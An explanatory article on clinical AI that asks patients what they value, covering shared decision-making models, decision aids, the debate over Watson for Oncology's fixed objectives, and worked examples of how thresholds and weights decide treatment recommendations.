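# Clinical AI that asks patients what they value and negotiates treatment with them

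## Treatment decisions that depend on what the patient wants

Some AI systems now talk with patients about what matters to them, such as living longer, staying comfortable or keeping their independence, and use the answers to help work out a treatment plan. Developers build them because many treatment choices are preference-sensitive, meaning that several options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Back surgery is a common example. Two people's scans may show the same herniated disc, a cushion between the bones of the spine that has bulged out and presses on a nerve, sending pain down the leg. One does heavy physical work and wants to get back to it as soon as possible. The other badly wants to avoid an operation, even if recovery takes longer. The physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel describe patients like these in The Star's *AI can't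 answer this crucial question for patients*, and argue that the right treatment for each depends on the patient's life, which the scan doesn't show.

The medical evidence leaves room for both choices. Unless there are urgent signs such as worsening weakness in the leg, doctors start with exercise, physical therapy and medication, and consider surgery if disabling pain persists. *Comparative Outcomes of Surgical and Non-Surgical Treatment in Patients with Lumbar Radiculopathy* (Mahmutović, Safiye and colleagues, 2026) gives faster relief of leg pain as the main advantage of surgery. This advantage shrinks with time. In the Maine Lumbar Spine Study, summarised in *Nonsurgical treatment outcomes for surgical candidates with lumbar disc herniation*, the main symptom had improved after one year in 71% of patients who had surgery and 43% of those who did not. After ten years the figures were 69%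 and 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. A pooled analysis of 24 trials also found that the benefit faded, but the evidence was of low or very low certainty. According to Epocrates' *Surgical vs. nonsurgical treatment for sciatica* (2023), the analysis suggested surgery as an option for people who feel that quick relief outweighs the risks and costs, which is a judgement only the patient can make.

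A broken hip is different because the patient is in great pain, the diagnosis is clear, and surgeons everywhere agree on repairing it. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from a group that maps how medical practice varies across the United States, lists "no alternatives" for this condition. It also reports that rates of back surgery varied more than seven times as much as rates of hip fracture repair across 306 hospital regions in 2002–03.

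Figures on breast cancer surgery make it hard to believe that this variation came from patients wanting different things in different places. Women with early-stage disease can usually choose between removal of the whole breast and removal of the lump alone, and survival is about the same. In the early 1990s, 48% of Medicare patients in Elyria, Ohio, had the smaller operation, against less than 12% in Columbus and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon did virtually all the breast cancer surgery there and did not offer the smaller operation. These numbers are old, but they show how easily a doctor's preference can replace a patient's. Weinstein and Gurel estimate that roughly a quarter of US health spending goes to decisions where patients' preferences make a real difference.

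### Who decides, and whose values count

The standard remedy is shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient compare the options, discuss what matters to the patient and agree on a plan, which may be to have no treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, describes shared decision-making as a joint process that draws on both evidence and the person's preferences, beliefs and values.

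*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) sets out four answers to how far a doctor should go in shaping a patient's view, and medical ethicists still use them. It applies each one to the same patient, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not reached the lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work to support herself. Removing the lump and adding radiation gives her the same chance of survival as removing the breast. Whether chemotherapy would help her was disputed at the time.

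In the **paternalistic** model, the doctor assumes that everyone shares the same idea of a good outcome, picks the treatment, and gives the patient the information that will encourage her to accept it. This doctor tells the woman to have radiation and chemotherapy, judging that the possible extra years are worth a few months of hardship. An AI in this role would rank treatments by a goal its makers chose, such as survival, and recommend the top one. Critics said that Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, worked this way.

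The **informative** model assumes instead that the patient already knows her values and lacks only facts. The doctor supplies survival rates, the odds of recurrence and the details of open trials, then carries out whatever she picks. A risk calculator works this way, as does a chatbot that answers medical questions without recommending anything. The Emanuels' main objection is that people are often unsure what they want. People can also reflect on their wishes and change them, and a doctor who only provides facts doesn't help them do that.

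An **interpretive** doctor helps a patient whose values are half-formed and may conflict to work out what they are, then names the treatment that fits them. The doctor tells the woman that fighting the cancer matters to her, but so do her self-image and her time outside the hospital, which points to radiation without chemotherapy, and then asks whether this is right. An AI could do the same by asking open questions, writing a summary for the patient to correct and basing its recommendation on that summary. The Emanuels saw a danger that busy doctors would let their own values slip into their account of the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient would accept those values as hers. A fluent AI could make this mistake just as easily.

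In the **deliberative** model, the doctor goes further and argues with patients about which health-related values are worth having, without coercing them. The doctor advises the woman to join a chemotherapy trial, both because the care is good and because women in earlier trials made her own treatment possible. An AI in this role would tell the man with the bad back that he is giving too little weight to being able to walk at seventy, and explain why.

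Emanuel and Emanuel preferred the deliberative model. They argued that autonomy includes examining one's own values, and that doctors already try to change people's priorities when they urge smokers to quit. They also listed the objections that doctors have no special knowledge of how health should rank against other goods, and that a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor she saw. But patients do choose doctors partly for their values, for instance an obstetrician who favours many prenatal tests or one who does not. I find this point much weaker for AI, because a few companies' models may advise many people who cannot easily tell what priorities are built in.

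They did not think one model fits every case. Paternalism is right in an emergency, when stopping to ask could cost the patient's life, and the informative model may do for a single visit to a walk-in clinic. To illustrate the interpretive model, they described a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returned. It returned a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she no longer knew what she wanted. In *What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe argues that whether AI could replace doctors or only assist them depends on what kind of relationship medicine is supposed to offer.

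### How clinicians put it into practice

The Emanuels described ideals. For a doctor who wants to know what to say next, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, break the conversation into three steps:

1. **Team talk.** The clinician explains that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. A sample line is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best."
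2. **Option talk.** The two compare the alternatives, including the chance of each harm and benefit.
3. **Decision talk.** The clinician asks what matters most to the patient for this decision, and they settle on an option that reflects it.

Doctor and patient can go back a step or spread the conversation over several visits. The aim is to move the patient from a first reaction to a preference informed by an understanding of the options. The 2012 version did not include asking about goals. Elwyn and colleagues added it after consulting experts, interested groups and 316 practising doctors, 59% of whom thought the model could help in clinical practice. Patients had little say, as only seven of the 153 people who completed the wider survey gave "patient" as their role. The steps come with sample sentences, so a developer could turn them almost directly into instructions for a conversational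 AI.

Patient decision aids do part of this work on paper or on a screen. They are pamphlets, videos or websites that state the decision, lay out the options with their benefits and harms, and help people think about which features matter most to them. Researchers have tested them heavily. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a 2024 update from an organisation that pools medical trials, covers 209 trials with 107,698 adults and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids had these effects:

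| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | About 12 points higher on a 100-point scale | High |
| Accurate sense of the risks | 94% more likely | High |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 75% more likely | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

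The result on matching values matters most here, and it is the only one in the table that Cochrane rates as moderate rather than high certainty, because only 21 of the 209 trials reported it. The measure is also fairly crude. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), most of these trials used a scale that combines what patients know, their attitude to the option and whether they took it up. Someone who understands screening, likes the idea and gets screened counts as a match, whatever their reasons for liking it. The trials also measured this right after people used the aid, so they don't show how people saw the choice a year later.

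Even so, decision aids are the standard that a conversational system has to beat. If a trial compares such a system only with usual care, it could find benefits that a good pamphlet would also have achieved. Decision aids can also change how often patients have surgery. The Dartmouth Atlas Project describes two American health plans that gave men with enlarged prostates a decision aid in the early 1990s. Prostate surgery fell by 40%, while the rate at a comparison site stayed the same.

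### Why doctors often do not ask

In many consultations, clinicians don't seriously ask what the patient wants. In *Exploring the MAPPING application to facilitate risk communication and shared decision-making*, observers scored gynaecologists' consultations with cancer patients from 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort). The average score for drawing out the patient's preferences was 0.50, halfway between no effort and minimal effort.

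When clinicians don't discuss values with patients, the usual explanation is lack of time. Emanuel and Emanuel wrote that these discussions take a lot of time, and that payment systems penalise doctors who spend it. They added that many doctors lack the training to explain the values behind their own recommendations. Elwyn and colleagues also mention poor fit with the clinic's workflow, but consider doctors' attitudes the harder problem. The Cochrane figures partly support that view, since using a decision aid during the consultation added only a minute and a half, and using one beforehand made no clear difference to its length. If so little added time puts clinicians off, time can't be the only reason. Deeper conversations do take longer, though, including serious illness conversations with people who may be near the end of life. Software could help most clearly with those, since it can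 talk with a patient for an hour on the evening before an appointment.

### What a dialogue system is

A dialogue system is software that converses with a person over several turns. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. At each turn, the model processes the conversation so far and any instructions from whoever set up the system, then generates a reply piece by piece instead of using one written in advance.

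Older tools are more rigid. A questionnaire asks fixed questions and accepts only the kinds of answer its designers anticipated. A risk calculator estimates a probability from facts such as age and medical history. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 studies of tools that mostly predict risks or tailor information. One tool estimates a patient's chance of common complications after surgery. A few collect patients' preferences. For example, men with prostate cancer enter theirs into a web tool before the appointment, and the clinician gets a printout.

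The woman with leukaemia could tell a dialogue system about her grandchild, which forms don't ask about. The system could ask when the baby is due and what she would be willing to go through to be there. It could also pass her details to a risk calculator and explain the result in words she understands. But errors are harder to catch than in a decision aid, because developers can test only a sample of what a dialogue system might write, whereas they can check every sentence of a decision aid before a patient reads it.

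Weinstein, who also works for Microsoft, and Gurel argue that AI cannot address the question "What matters most to you?" That fairly describes a risk calculator, but a dialogue system can at least ask the question and follow up on the reply. The remaining disagreement is about what the system does with the answer.

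## Fixed objectives and adjustable values in clinical AI

Many clinical systems have nowhere to put a patient's answer, because their designers settled in advance what counts as a good result. A fixed objective is a goal, or a weighting of goals, that designers build into a system and apply to every patient alike. Suppose a system scores each treatment by multiplying each expected outcome by a weight and adding up the results:

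score = (weight on survival × expected survival) + (weight on comfort × expected comfort) + …

The expected outcomes depend on the patient's age, test results and other medical facts. The weights set how much each outcome counts. The objective is fixed if the list of outcomes and the weights are the same for every patient. A system with a fixed objective can still recommend different treatments to a frail 80-year-old and a fit 50-year-old, because they face different odds. But two patients with the same medical facts will always get the same recommendation, however differently they feel about living longer or staying comfortable.

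### Where the weights hide

Nobody has to write the weights down, so they can be hard to find, but the outcome that designers train a system to predict can reveal them. Some American health programmes offer extra care to patients with high risk scores, and one algorithm for producing those scores used past medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients used fewer services than white patients even when they had insurance. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) recounts that the algorithm therefore underestimated their need, and too few of them got into the programmes. A doctor looking at the score could not have seen that its designers had in effect equated need with cost.

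Rankings of treatments also contain hidden value judgments. A program must rank treatments by some measure, such as length of life, and anything the measure leaves out has no effect on the ranking. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the term "machine paternalism" for systems that impose their makers' values on patients in this way.

The weights can also be built into a threshold. Many programs that read scans calculate the probability of cancer and then turn it into advice, such as calling the patient back if the probability is above the threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer, and patients disagree about that.

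When a patient has stated no priorities, a language model's advice reflects its own. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports Isaac Kohane's view that the human feedback used in training teaches a model whose perspective to put first, and that this feedback matters even more than biased data.

### The argument over Watson for Oncology

Most of the philosophical debate about fixed objectives concerns Watson for Oncology, which IBM began selling to hospitals around 2014. The program took details from the patient's record, which the doctor checked, and returned a list of treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used it to argue that medical AI could undo decades of progress towards shared decision-making. The argument has four premises:

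1. The best treatment depends partly on the patient's values, and patients differ.
2. Watson ranked treatments by a single value, living longer, for everyone.
3. Doctors and patients could not easily see this, so they might take the list for the correct answer to a purely medical question.
4. Respect for autonomy requires the patient's values to shape the ranking from the start. If doctor and patient discuss values only once the list is on the screen, those values become a reaction to it.

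McDougall concluded that "doctor knows best" could return as "computer knows best". McDougall's remedy was value-flexible AI, which adapts its recommendations to each patient's values and treatment goals and helps doctors discuss them.

The premise about living longer is the weakest. Watson displayed disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and a treatment can lengthen this without lengthening life. This figure also probably did not determine the ranking. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's version of a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, found that Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told it which treatments they preferred for which patients. The recommendations were not based on whether earlier patients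 had lived or died.

The reporters sat in while three of these doctors and five IBM engineers worked on bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The options included removing the bladder, which the surgeon present said seldom cures such patients, and more chemotherapy with radiation. The doctors had little evidence but chose colours anyway. One of the hospital's lead trainers called its doctors' influence on Watson "a very unapologetic bias".

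This makes McDougall's description of Watson less accurate but the worry behind it more serious. If IBM had built in the goal of longer life, it could have shown that goal on the screen, and a patient could have objected. Instead, Watson copied those doctors' mix of priorities, which nobody had spelled out.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raised three objections to McDougall's argument. The weakest is that McDougall makes Watson sound more threatening than it is by calling it AI when it is only machine learning. The problem McDougall describes doesn't depend on that label, since a printed table that ranked treatments by survival would raise it too.

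Di Nucci also objects that McDougall judges a whole technology by one version of one product. He argues that machine learning can handle so much information that it is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of each patient's wishes. McDougall could accept most of this, since value-flexible design is a proposal to build systems that take account of those wishes. But more medical data won't be enough to produce such systems. Records from a million patients can improve the estimate of how long a woman will live after chemotherapy, and might show what similar women chose, but they can't show how much she would mind losing the feeling in her fingers. Personalised medicine usually means better predictions for each patient, without any change to the weight given to each outcome.

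The strongest objection is that Watson only offered evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient still chose the treatment together. Di Nucci argues that patients have a right to take part in that choice, but not in producing the advice. Doctors have always offered patients options in some order of preference, so a ranked list is not new.

Whether this works depends on what people do with the advice. At a Florida hospital, oncologists had already chosen the chemotherapy regimen that Watson suggested for a 73-year-old with lung cancer, so the advice made little difference. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, Watson's advice was effectively the decision. The doctors there followed it nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, later allowed for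 this difference by describing a continuum of uses, from giving Watson very little say to giving it full control over what to recommend.

They also examined IBM's main evidence for Watson, which was how often it agreed with doctors. In an Indian study that IBM helped fund, agreement was 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. The researchers used a generous test, counting a match whenever the doctors' choice was among Watson's green or amber options. A Danish hospital found agreement of only about 33% and did not buy the system. Even perfect agreement would not show whether Watson's recommendations fit patients' values, because Watson and the doctors could both overlook that a patient wants no more chemotherapy.

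Di Nucci ends with the opposite worry, that including the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and "not purely medical". This is in tension with the earlier claim that machine learning is well suited to including it. A ranking by survival isn't purely medical either, since it gives comfort a weight of zero. The worry about opacity is more convincing, because if a program combines evidence and values into one score, a doctor can't tell whether surgery came first because it works better or because the patient was modeled as unafraid of operations. A good design would show the expected outcomes and the weights placed on them separately.

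In the reply *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) rejected Di Nucci's description of the argument as "technoapocalyptic" and repeated that systems like Watson create opportunities for shared decision-making as well as risks. Their disagreement is fairly narrow. McDougall wants the ranking to include patients' values, while Di Nucci would mostly leave them to the conversation that follows.

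### Putting the dispute to a test

Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed a way to settle part of this dispute with evidence. They separate two possible effects. The way Watson presents results could affect how patients make up their minds, and the way it produces its knowledge could affect whether patients can act on what they want. They then borrow value congruence from research on patient decision aids, where it measures how well a treatment fits the patient's own values. A worse fit among patients whose doctors used Watson than among other patients would give McDougall's fear some support, while an equal or better fit would make Di Nucci's confidence in doctors look justified. Trials of decision aids have measured this fit only crudely, so a fair test would need a better scale.

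Debrabander and Mertes also connect McDougall's proposal to value-sensitive design, an older approach in which designers ask which values a technology affects, study the people it will affect, and look for technical features that support those values. In practice this work has mostly dealt with values a whole group shares, such as privacy. Value-flexible design applies the same approach to values that differ from user to user.

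Watson for Oncology did not last long enough to test McDougall's argument. IBM had completed no study of the product's effects on patients by the time of the STAT investigation, and it shelved the product at the end of 2020, as Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health division's data and products to an investment firm, according to AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. Watson's failure is poor evidence for McDougall's argument, because neglect of patients' values does not seem to have caused it. Lohr blames IBM's choice of big, difficult projects, and doctors told STAT that Watson was slow to update and relied too heavily on American practice.

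### Is it enough for doctors to know the goal?

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* accepts that machine paternalism is a danger but argues that value-flexible design goes further than necessary, because a doctor who knows that a program ranks treatments by survival can tell the patient so, ask what matters to them and adjust the advice. Hospitals could do this now with their existing systems.

This solution requires doctors to know the goal, which nobody could have stated precisely in Watson's case. They also have to ask patients what they want, and the gynaecologists whose consultations were scored by observers made almost no effort to do so. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, object more generally to treating AI output like any other medical evidence and relying on doctors to use it responsibly, because a doctor who can't see how a system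 reached its result can't explain the trade-offs behind it to a patient, or properly answer for them. For most medical AI, they favour having doctors and designers work together from the design stage on.

Labels could make the doctor's task easier. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to test each model on a library of short cases in which values affect the right answer, and to publish the results as a label with the model. A label might show that a model's answers usually match what most insurers prefer rather than what most patients prefer. Labels record what a model does, so they would work even for a program like Watson whose makers can't state its goal. They would help a hospital choose between products, but they could not show a doctor what the next patient wants.

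### Thresholds that fit the patient

Thresholds are the easiest place to see what value-flexible design would involve, because a little algebra shows which values a given cut-off assumes. Let p be the probability that a spot on a scan is cancer. Call the harm of a needless investigation F, for false alarm, and the harm of a missed cancer M. Investigating makes sense when the expected harm of doing nothing is greater than the expected harm of going ahead:

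p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Stanford HAI's news article *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) uses 80% as an example of a built-in threshold. For F / (F + M) to equal 0.8, F must be four times M, so this threshold implies that a needless investigation is four times as bad as a missed cancer. Few patients who understood this would agree with it. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy should have a threshold of 5%.

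The article describes a commentary by Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski, who argue that no single threshold suits everyone. They propose that patients fill in a short questionnaire before the scan, modelled on those financial advisers use to learn how much risk a client will accept. It might ask whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a dangerous one. Either the software would use the answers to set a personal threshold, or the doctor would get the raw probability and weigh it against the answers.

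The four acknowledge several practical problems. The wording of a question can sway the answer. Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, in which doctors find a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so they can't easily say how much they want to avoid it. A patient who normally hates false alarms may want extra caution this time, and needs a way to say so. Some patients will have no view, so somebody has to choose a default threshold for the software to use with them.

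Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected arrangements without a doctor, even when the software took their values into account. They preferred the doctor to combine the probability with what the patient wants. The commentary also cites a large Dutch survey in which the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. These findings are about scans and date from before chatbots were in wide use, so people may feel differently about software they can talk to. Still, they suggest that patients can want their values considered without wanting a machine to weigh them.

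### How one number picks the treatment

Choosing a treatment usually involves more than one kind of outcome, and here the weights matter even more. Take an invented patient with a slow-growing tumour. Surgery gives her 10.0 expected years of life, but leaves her with a function score of 0.6, where 1 means that she can do everything she could before. Surveillance, which means regular checks and treatment only if the tumour grows, gives her 9.4 years and a function score of 0.9. A program scores each option with a weight w between 0 and 1:

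score = w × (years / 10) + (1 − w) × function

This comes to 0.6 + 0.4w for surgery and 0.9 + 0.04w for surveillance. Surgery has the higher value only if 0.36w is greater than 0.3, so w must be above 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Weight on length of life (w) | Surgery | Surveillance | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.920 | Surveillance |
| 0.8 | 0.920 | 0.932 | Surveillance |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.936 | Surgery |
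| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.940 | Surgery |

A designer who sets w at 0.9 sends every patient like her to surgery, and one who sets it at 0.8 sends none, though neither has made a medical mistake. Leaving function out of the program doesn't avoid the problem, because that is the same as setting w at 1.

Asking the patient to name her own w would not help much, because the number has no meaning apart from the scale the program uses for years. If the program divided years by 20 instead of 10, the tipping point would move from 5/6 to 10/11, even though neither she nor her options had changed. It would be better to ask her whether she would accept being noticeably less able to do things for the rest of her life in return for about seven more months, because her answer would settle this choice without any weights.

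Some choices have no tipping point. If surveillance gave her 10.1 years, it would beat surgery at every value of w, and a fixed weight would do no harm. A developer can check by varying w from 0 to 1 and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation changes, the decision is preference-sensitive and the program should find out what the patient wants.

### Fixed, set or learned

Designers can handle w in three ways. With **fixed weights**, they choose w themselves. This is quick and consistent, and it suits cases like a broken hip, where almost everyone wants the same thing.

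With **weights the user sets**, the patient or doctor moves a slider or fills in a questionnaire, as in the proposal for cancer screening. The patient can see and change the weights, but she has to understand what she is setting. Many people will also leave a slider at its default setting, which can in effect become a fixed weight.

With **uncertain weights learned in conversation**, the program starts with a range of possible weights and narrows it as the patient talks. Suppose it first treats every w between 0.6 and 1 as equally likely. The average is 0.8, so surveillance comes out slightly ahead, but there is a 42% chance that her true w is above 5/6 and that surgery suits her better. That is a good reason to ask another question before recommending anything, and methods exist for choosing the most useful question. If she says that she lives alone up three flights of stairs and dreads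 having to move, the range shifts down and surveillance becomes a much safer recommendation.

*Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* makes a similar proposal for intensive care, in which a program could become "value-aware" through conversation and then help the doctor consider the trade-offs. The article is a conceptual argument and does not test a working system.

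A program that learns each patient's weights may still have a fixed objective. Its designers have given it the same goal for every patient, which is to find that patient's weights and then maximise the score. Under a strict reading of the definition, that goal is a higher-order fixed objective.

McDougall's main complaint, that AI recommendations don't reflect the individual patient's values, doesn't apply to a system that asks patients what they value and uses their answers. Two patients with the same tumour can get different recommendations because they want different things. The system's procedure is fixed, but so is shared decision-making, in which the clinician goes through the same steps with every patient. If following a set procedure were enough to make advice paternalistic, all doctors' advice would be paternalistic.

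The procedure does harm when it leaves out something the patient cares about. This program considers only years of life and function, so a woman whose greatest fear is becoming a burden on her daughter has no weight to adjust for that. It also counts every year equally, which doesn't fit someone who badly wants to live until a grandchild is born and cares much less about the years after.

Even adding the outcomes together is a choice. Health economists often multiply years by quality of life instead, which here gives 6.0 for surgery and about 8.5 for surveillance. Surveillance then scores higher, and there is no w to set. Some patients don't want to maximise anything. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is setting a limit on treatment that no gain in survival can outweigh.

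A dialogue system can deal with some of this by adding the daughter to the list of outcomes when the patient mentions her, and by treating a refusal as a limit on the plan instead of one more item in the score. It will have more trouble with the assumption that the patient already has weights to find. The woman with leukaemia no longer knew what she wanted once her disease returned. Her w might not exist yet when a program tried to estimate it, and the program's questions could help create it.

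## Preferences, values and aspirations, and whether they exist before anyone asks

A program that asks patients what they want could be trying to learn several different things, and some of them are more likely than others to exist before it asks. It helps to separate four:

- A **preference** ranks particular options, such as surgery over radiation.
- A **goal** is a result someone wants to bring about, such as being back at work by spring.
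- A **value** is something a person considers important in life, whatever the decision.
- An **aspiration** is a value or way of life that a person is trying to acquire and does not yet fully hold.

A hypothetical 74-year-old widower has failing kidneys and a heart condition that rules out a transplant. He could go to a hospital three times a week for dialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood. He could do another form of dialysis himself at home each night, running fluid in and out of his belly. His daughter has offered to take him in and learn to operate a blood-cleaning machine at her house. Or he could go without dialysis, treat only his symptoms, and probably die sooner.

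| What he says | What it is | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather nurses handled the machine than do it myself." | Preference | Hospital dialysis |
| "I want to spend next summer with my brother in Portugal." | Goal | Dialysis by himself at night, since suppliers can deliver the fluid abroad |
| "I've never let anyone else run my days." | Value | No dialysis |
| "I'm trying to learn to let people look after me." | Aspiration | Dialysis at his daughter's house |

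A program that acted on only the patient's first sentence would send him to the hospital. He might no longer prefer the hospital once a nurse showed him how the home equipment works, and his goal will no longer apply after the summer. He has probably held the value all his adult life, which is a reason to trust it, though he formed it while he was healthy.

Values are also easy to miss. Berry, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *It's good to know you're not a stranger every time*, sort them into activities, abilities, principles, relationships, emotions and possessions, and report that patients often don't mention them because they seem medically irrelevant. One man who had to give up his woodshop after decades because of fatigue and depression told his doctors about the symptoms but never mentioned the woodshop. Most formal tools would not have helped him bring it up. In a review of 98 methods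 for clarifying patients' values, which Berry and colleagues cite, 61% offered preset options and 91% did not encourage patients to revisit their answers.

### Trying to acquire a value

Aspirations are the hardest of the four to fit into a program. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard contrasts them with ordinary self-improvement. Someone who joins a gym to get healthier already values health and is working out what it requires. An aspirant only partly understands the value she is seeking. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which she partly understands now but will fully understand only when she becomes the person she aspires to be. The widower might try a week at his daughter's because he misses having company at dinner, while suspecting that being cared for is good in some way he can't yet appreciate.

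This looks paradoxical. If his new value follows from values he already has, he isn't really changing, and if it doesn't, the change seems to happen to him rather than be something he does. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The aspirant judges his present efforts by the outlook he is trying to reach, even though he understands it imperfectly. A scoring program has only the weights he holds today. Moving in with his daughter scores badly on those weights, so the program would advise against the change he is trying to make.

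Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, objects that aspiring and pretending can be hard to tell apart, even for the person doing it. A person trying to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and other people's expectations make it harder to know. Patients face many such expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example from Elizabeth Barnes, in which disabled people can easily come to see themselves as a "brave inspiration", while society makes it much harder for them to see themselves as thriving in an unconventional body. The widower may talk about accepting help because his daughter wants to hear it. A system could not tell from one sentence whether that is his reason, but it could ask what he has tried so far and how it went.

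### How the question shapes the answer

The psychologist Paul Slovic describes three views of what happens when people report their values. Values might exist before anyone asks, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can. People might simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might form their values while answering. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that the evidence best fits the third view for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about surgical treatments.

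Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, both were worth nine chips:

safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9

long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

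People chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when Slovic and Lichtenstein asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. This is probably because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

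Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this finding. They had economists run the sessions in case people behaved oddly around psychologists, but the preference reversals persisted. Later experiments did eliminate them, in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a patient deciding whether to start dialysis can't practice the choice first.

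In another of Slovic's examples, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give more weight to an option's most important feature when they choose between options than when they make them equally attractive.

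The form of the question could therefore change the treatment for the woman with the slow-growing tumour, and no one form is clearly right. If length of life matters most to her, she may seem to put more weight on survival when asked whether she would give up some function for seven more months than when asked how many more months would make that loss worthwhile.

A preference can also fade soon after the decision. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were deciding, then returned to where they had started within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. Simon interprets this to mean that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the return to a starting point also suggests something more lasting underneath. Both could be true if people build specific preferences from more basic values, as Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012)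 describe in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*. The widower has disliked depending on others for decades, though he may never have had an opinion about dialysis machines.

### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

The best-known medical evidence concerns a choice between surgery and radiation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. Surgery could offer better odds of living five years but carried that risk, so they concluded that radiation would suit several of these patients better. Four years later, McNeil and Pauker, with Harold Sox and Amos Tversky, showed how much such attitudes depend on wording.

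For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), they asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer. Some people saw the results as numbers of survivors:

| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

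Others saw the same results as deaths per 100 patients: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Among people who read about survival, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors' choices too. McNeil and colleagues thought that going from no deaths to 10 feels like a bigger change than going from 100 survivors to 90.

Part of the effect may come from bad arithmetic. When Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version and only 20.0% in the version about deaths. Several students who read about deaths had added the cumulative figures together and got 108 dead out of 100. The researchers then rewrote the figures so that each death was counted only once, with 10 people dying during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more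 within five years. With this wording, 71.1% chose surgery, compared with 73.3% in the survival version.

This is encouraging, because clearer writing can correct a misreading. But only 45 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 17 points like the one in 1982. Misreading also doesn't explain why surgery appealed more to McNeil's participants when the researchers named the treatments. A choice based on 108 imaginary deaths is weak evidence of what anyone values, so a dialogue system should give both survival and death figures that add up, and check the patient's understanding before recording a preference.

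### When illness changes the person

Even a carefully considered preference can change once a patient lives with the outcome. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx, for which surgery offers better survival than radiation but takes away the patient's natural voice. About 20% would have chosen radiation to keep their voices. The participants had not lived with this loss, and people often misjudge what such losses would be like. Many people with serious disabilities rate their quality of life as good, while outsiders expect it to be poor, a gap that researchers call the disability paradox.

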